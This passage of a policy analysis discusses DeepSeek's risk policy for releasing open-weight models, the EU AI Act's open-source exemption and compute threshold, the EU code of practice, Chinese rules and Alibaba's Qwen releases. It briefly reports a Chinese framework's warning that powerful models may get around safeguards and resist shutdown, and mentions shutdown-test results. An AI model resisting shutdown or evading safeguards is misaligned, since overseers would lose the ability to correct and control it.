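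Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will reliably keep rules they set themselves when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek became popular largely because people could download its models, so every refusal to publish would hurt it commercially. But keeping the strongest models closed could also benefit DeepSeek because, as Inc. Russia notes, business customers could become more dependent on its hosted service. An outside check would be useful in both cases, since a company might call a model safe in order to publish it or dangerous in order to charge for it.

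### The EU's exemption and where it ends

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the European market wherever the developer is based. The developer must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties if they let people use, change and share the model freely, and publish the weights with information about the model's architecture and use.

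This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, although the developer can contest this. A common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where only the parameters that the model uses for each token count. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. A model with twice the active parameters and twice the text would need four times as many operations, about 1.3 × 10²⁵, and its developer would lose the exemption.

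The developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking it, reduce any systemic risks the tests reveal, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. None of these duties forbids publishing the weights. Under the Act, however, the developer must show that the risk is acceptable, which is difficult for a dangerous model that anyone can alter.

A code of practice from July 2025 gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter covers almost the same four risks as DeepSeek's policy, but adds radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers who sign the code must define in advance how much risk they will accept, leave a safety margin, and restrict or withhold any model that exceeds the limit. The close similarity suggests that DeepSeek had the code in mind.

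The code also contains a comparison similar to L1. It exempts signatories from its security commitment for any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. The exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief could download the better model instead. The comparison is a weaker argument for publishing a new model's weights, since that model may be cheaper to run or easier to adapt.

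The main difference is who sees the full reasoning. Signatories must report their risk assessments to the EU's AI Office and usually bring in independent evaluators for models with systemic risk. DeepSeek promises the public a summary of its test results and reasons, but its policy requires only an internal record of the safety margin. The European Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could remove the official download of published weights, but not the copies people already have.

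### Chinese rules and Alibaba's flagship

Chinese regulation has mostly dealt with public online services inside the country, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Developers treated weights published on international sites as research tools. In September 2026 the national standards committee for cybersecurity issued the third version of its AI safety framework, which warns that the most powerful models may get around their safeguards and resist shutdown. The framework offers guidance and does not set up a licence for publishing weights.

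The government has also encouraged openness. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping urged a conference in Shanghai in July to seize a historic opportunity to encourage open source, and warned in the same speech about the pace of AI. Open weights had suited both the industry and the government until then, but the article suggests that limits may now be necessary.

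China's draft export controls of October 2026 could matter more than the framework if the final rules covered model weights. An exporter normally needs to know who will receive a controlled product, but a public download has no list of recipients. A licence requirement for weights would therefore determine in practice whether a developer could publish them at all.

Alibaba has decided not to publish the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. It still publishes the weights of some models, and released Qwen4-35B-A3B on about the same day that DeepSeek's policy disappeared. Actualno reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also released advanced models with weaker offensive hacking skills. Holding back only the strongest model could be a safety measure, but it is also an ordinary way to sell a premium product. A policy like DeepSeek's at least gives outsiders some criteria for judging such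 a decision.

### Prohibition, voluntary limits and shared tiers

DeepSeek's policy is compatible with the July letter against prohibiting open weights, because the company would be limiting itself. The policy also repeats the familiar arguments that open weights help research and the economy, let outsiders examine a model's behaviour, allow organisations to keep their data on their own machines, and make customers less dependent on any one provider.

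The signatories and Anthropic's Dario Amodei disagreed over whether open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and Fangcun's experience gives each side some support. In Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, its chief executive, Xiaojian Li, argues that outsiders can examine open-weight models more thoroughly because developers of closed models limit access to the models' internal mechanisms. But the shutdown results come from watching what the model did, and a tester could do much of that through a hosted service. And after testers find a fault in an open-weight model, somebody still has to develop a safeguard that users can't simply remove.

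The signatories' argument that defenders need capable models of their own is stronger, and a general ban would remove harmless models along with dangerous ones. These are reasons to judge models individually, but they don't show that every model should eventually be public. DeepSeek, which is as committed to open weights as almost any large developer, has now accepted that some perhaps should not be.

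Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations proposed a middle course in *Beyond the Binary* in 2025. They wanted tiers of release in which the evidence of safety determines how open a model may be, and they addressed evaluators, standards bodies and governments as well as developers. DeepSeek has adopted the tiers, but it chooses the reference models, analyses the red lines, measures the margin and approves the result itself.

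Those jobs could be divided. A standards body might maintain the list of reference models and the red lines, and an independent laboratory might test any model in L2 or L3. Developers would continue to release L1 models after their own tests, so small developers would rarely have to pay for an outside review. The red lines would need to apply in L1 as well, or the shared system would have the same gap as DeepSeek's.

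Getting enough developers to join is difficult. A company that accepted the shared tiers could lose customers to one that refused, and the refusal would also raise the baseline for the rest. A government could make the tiers compulsory for developers in its own market, but it would have much less influence over a developer abroad whose weights its citizens can download.
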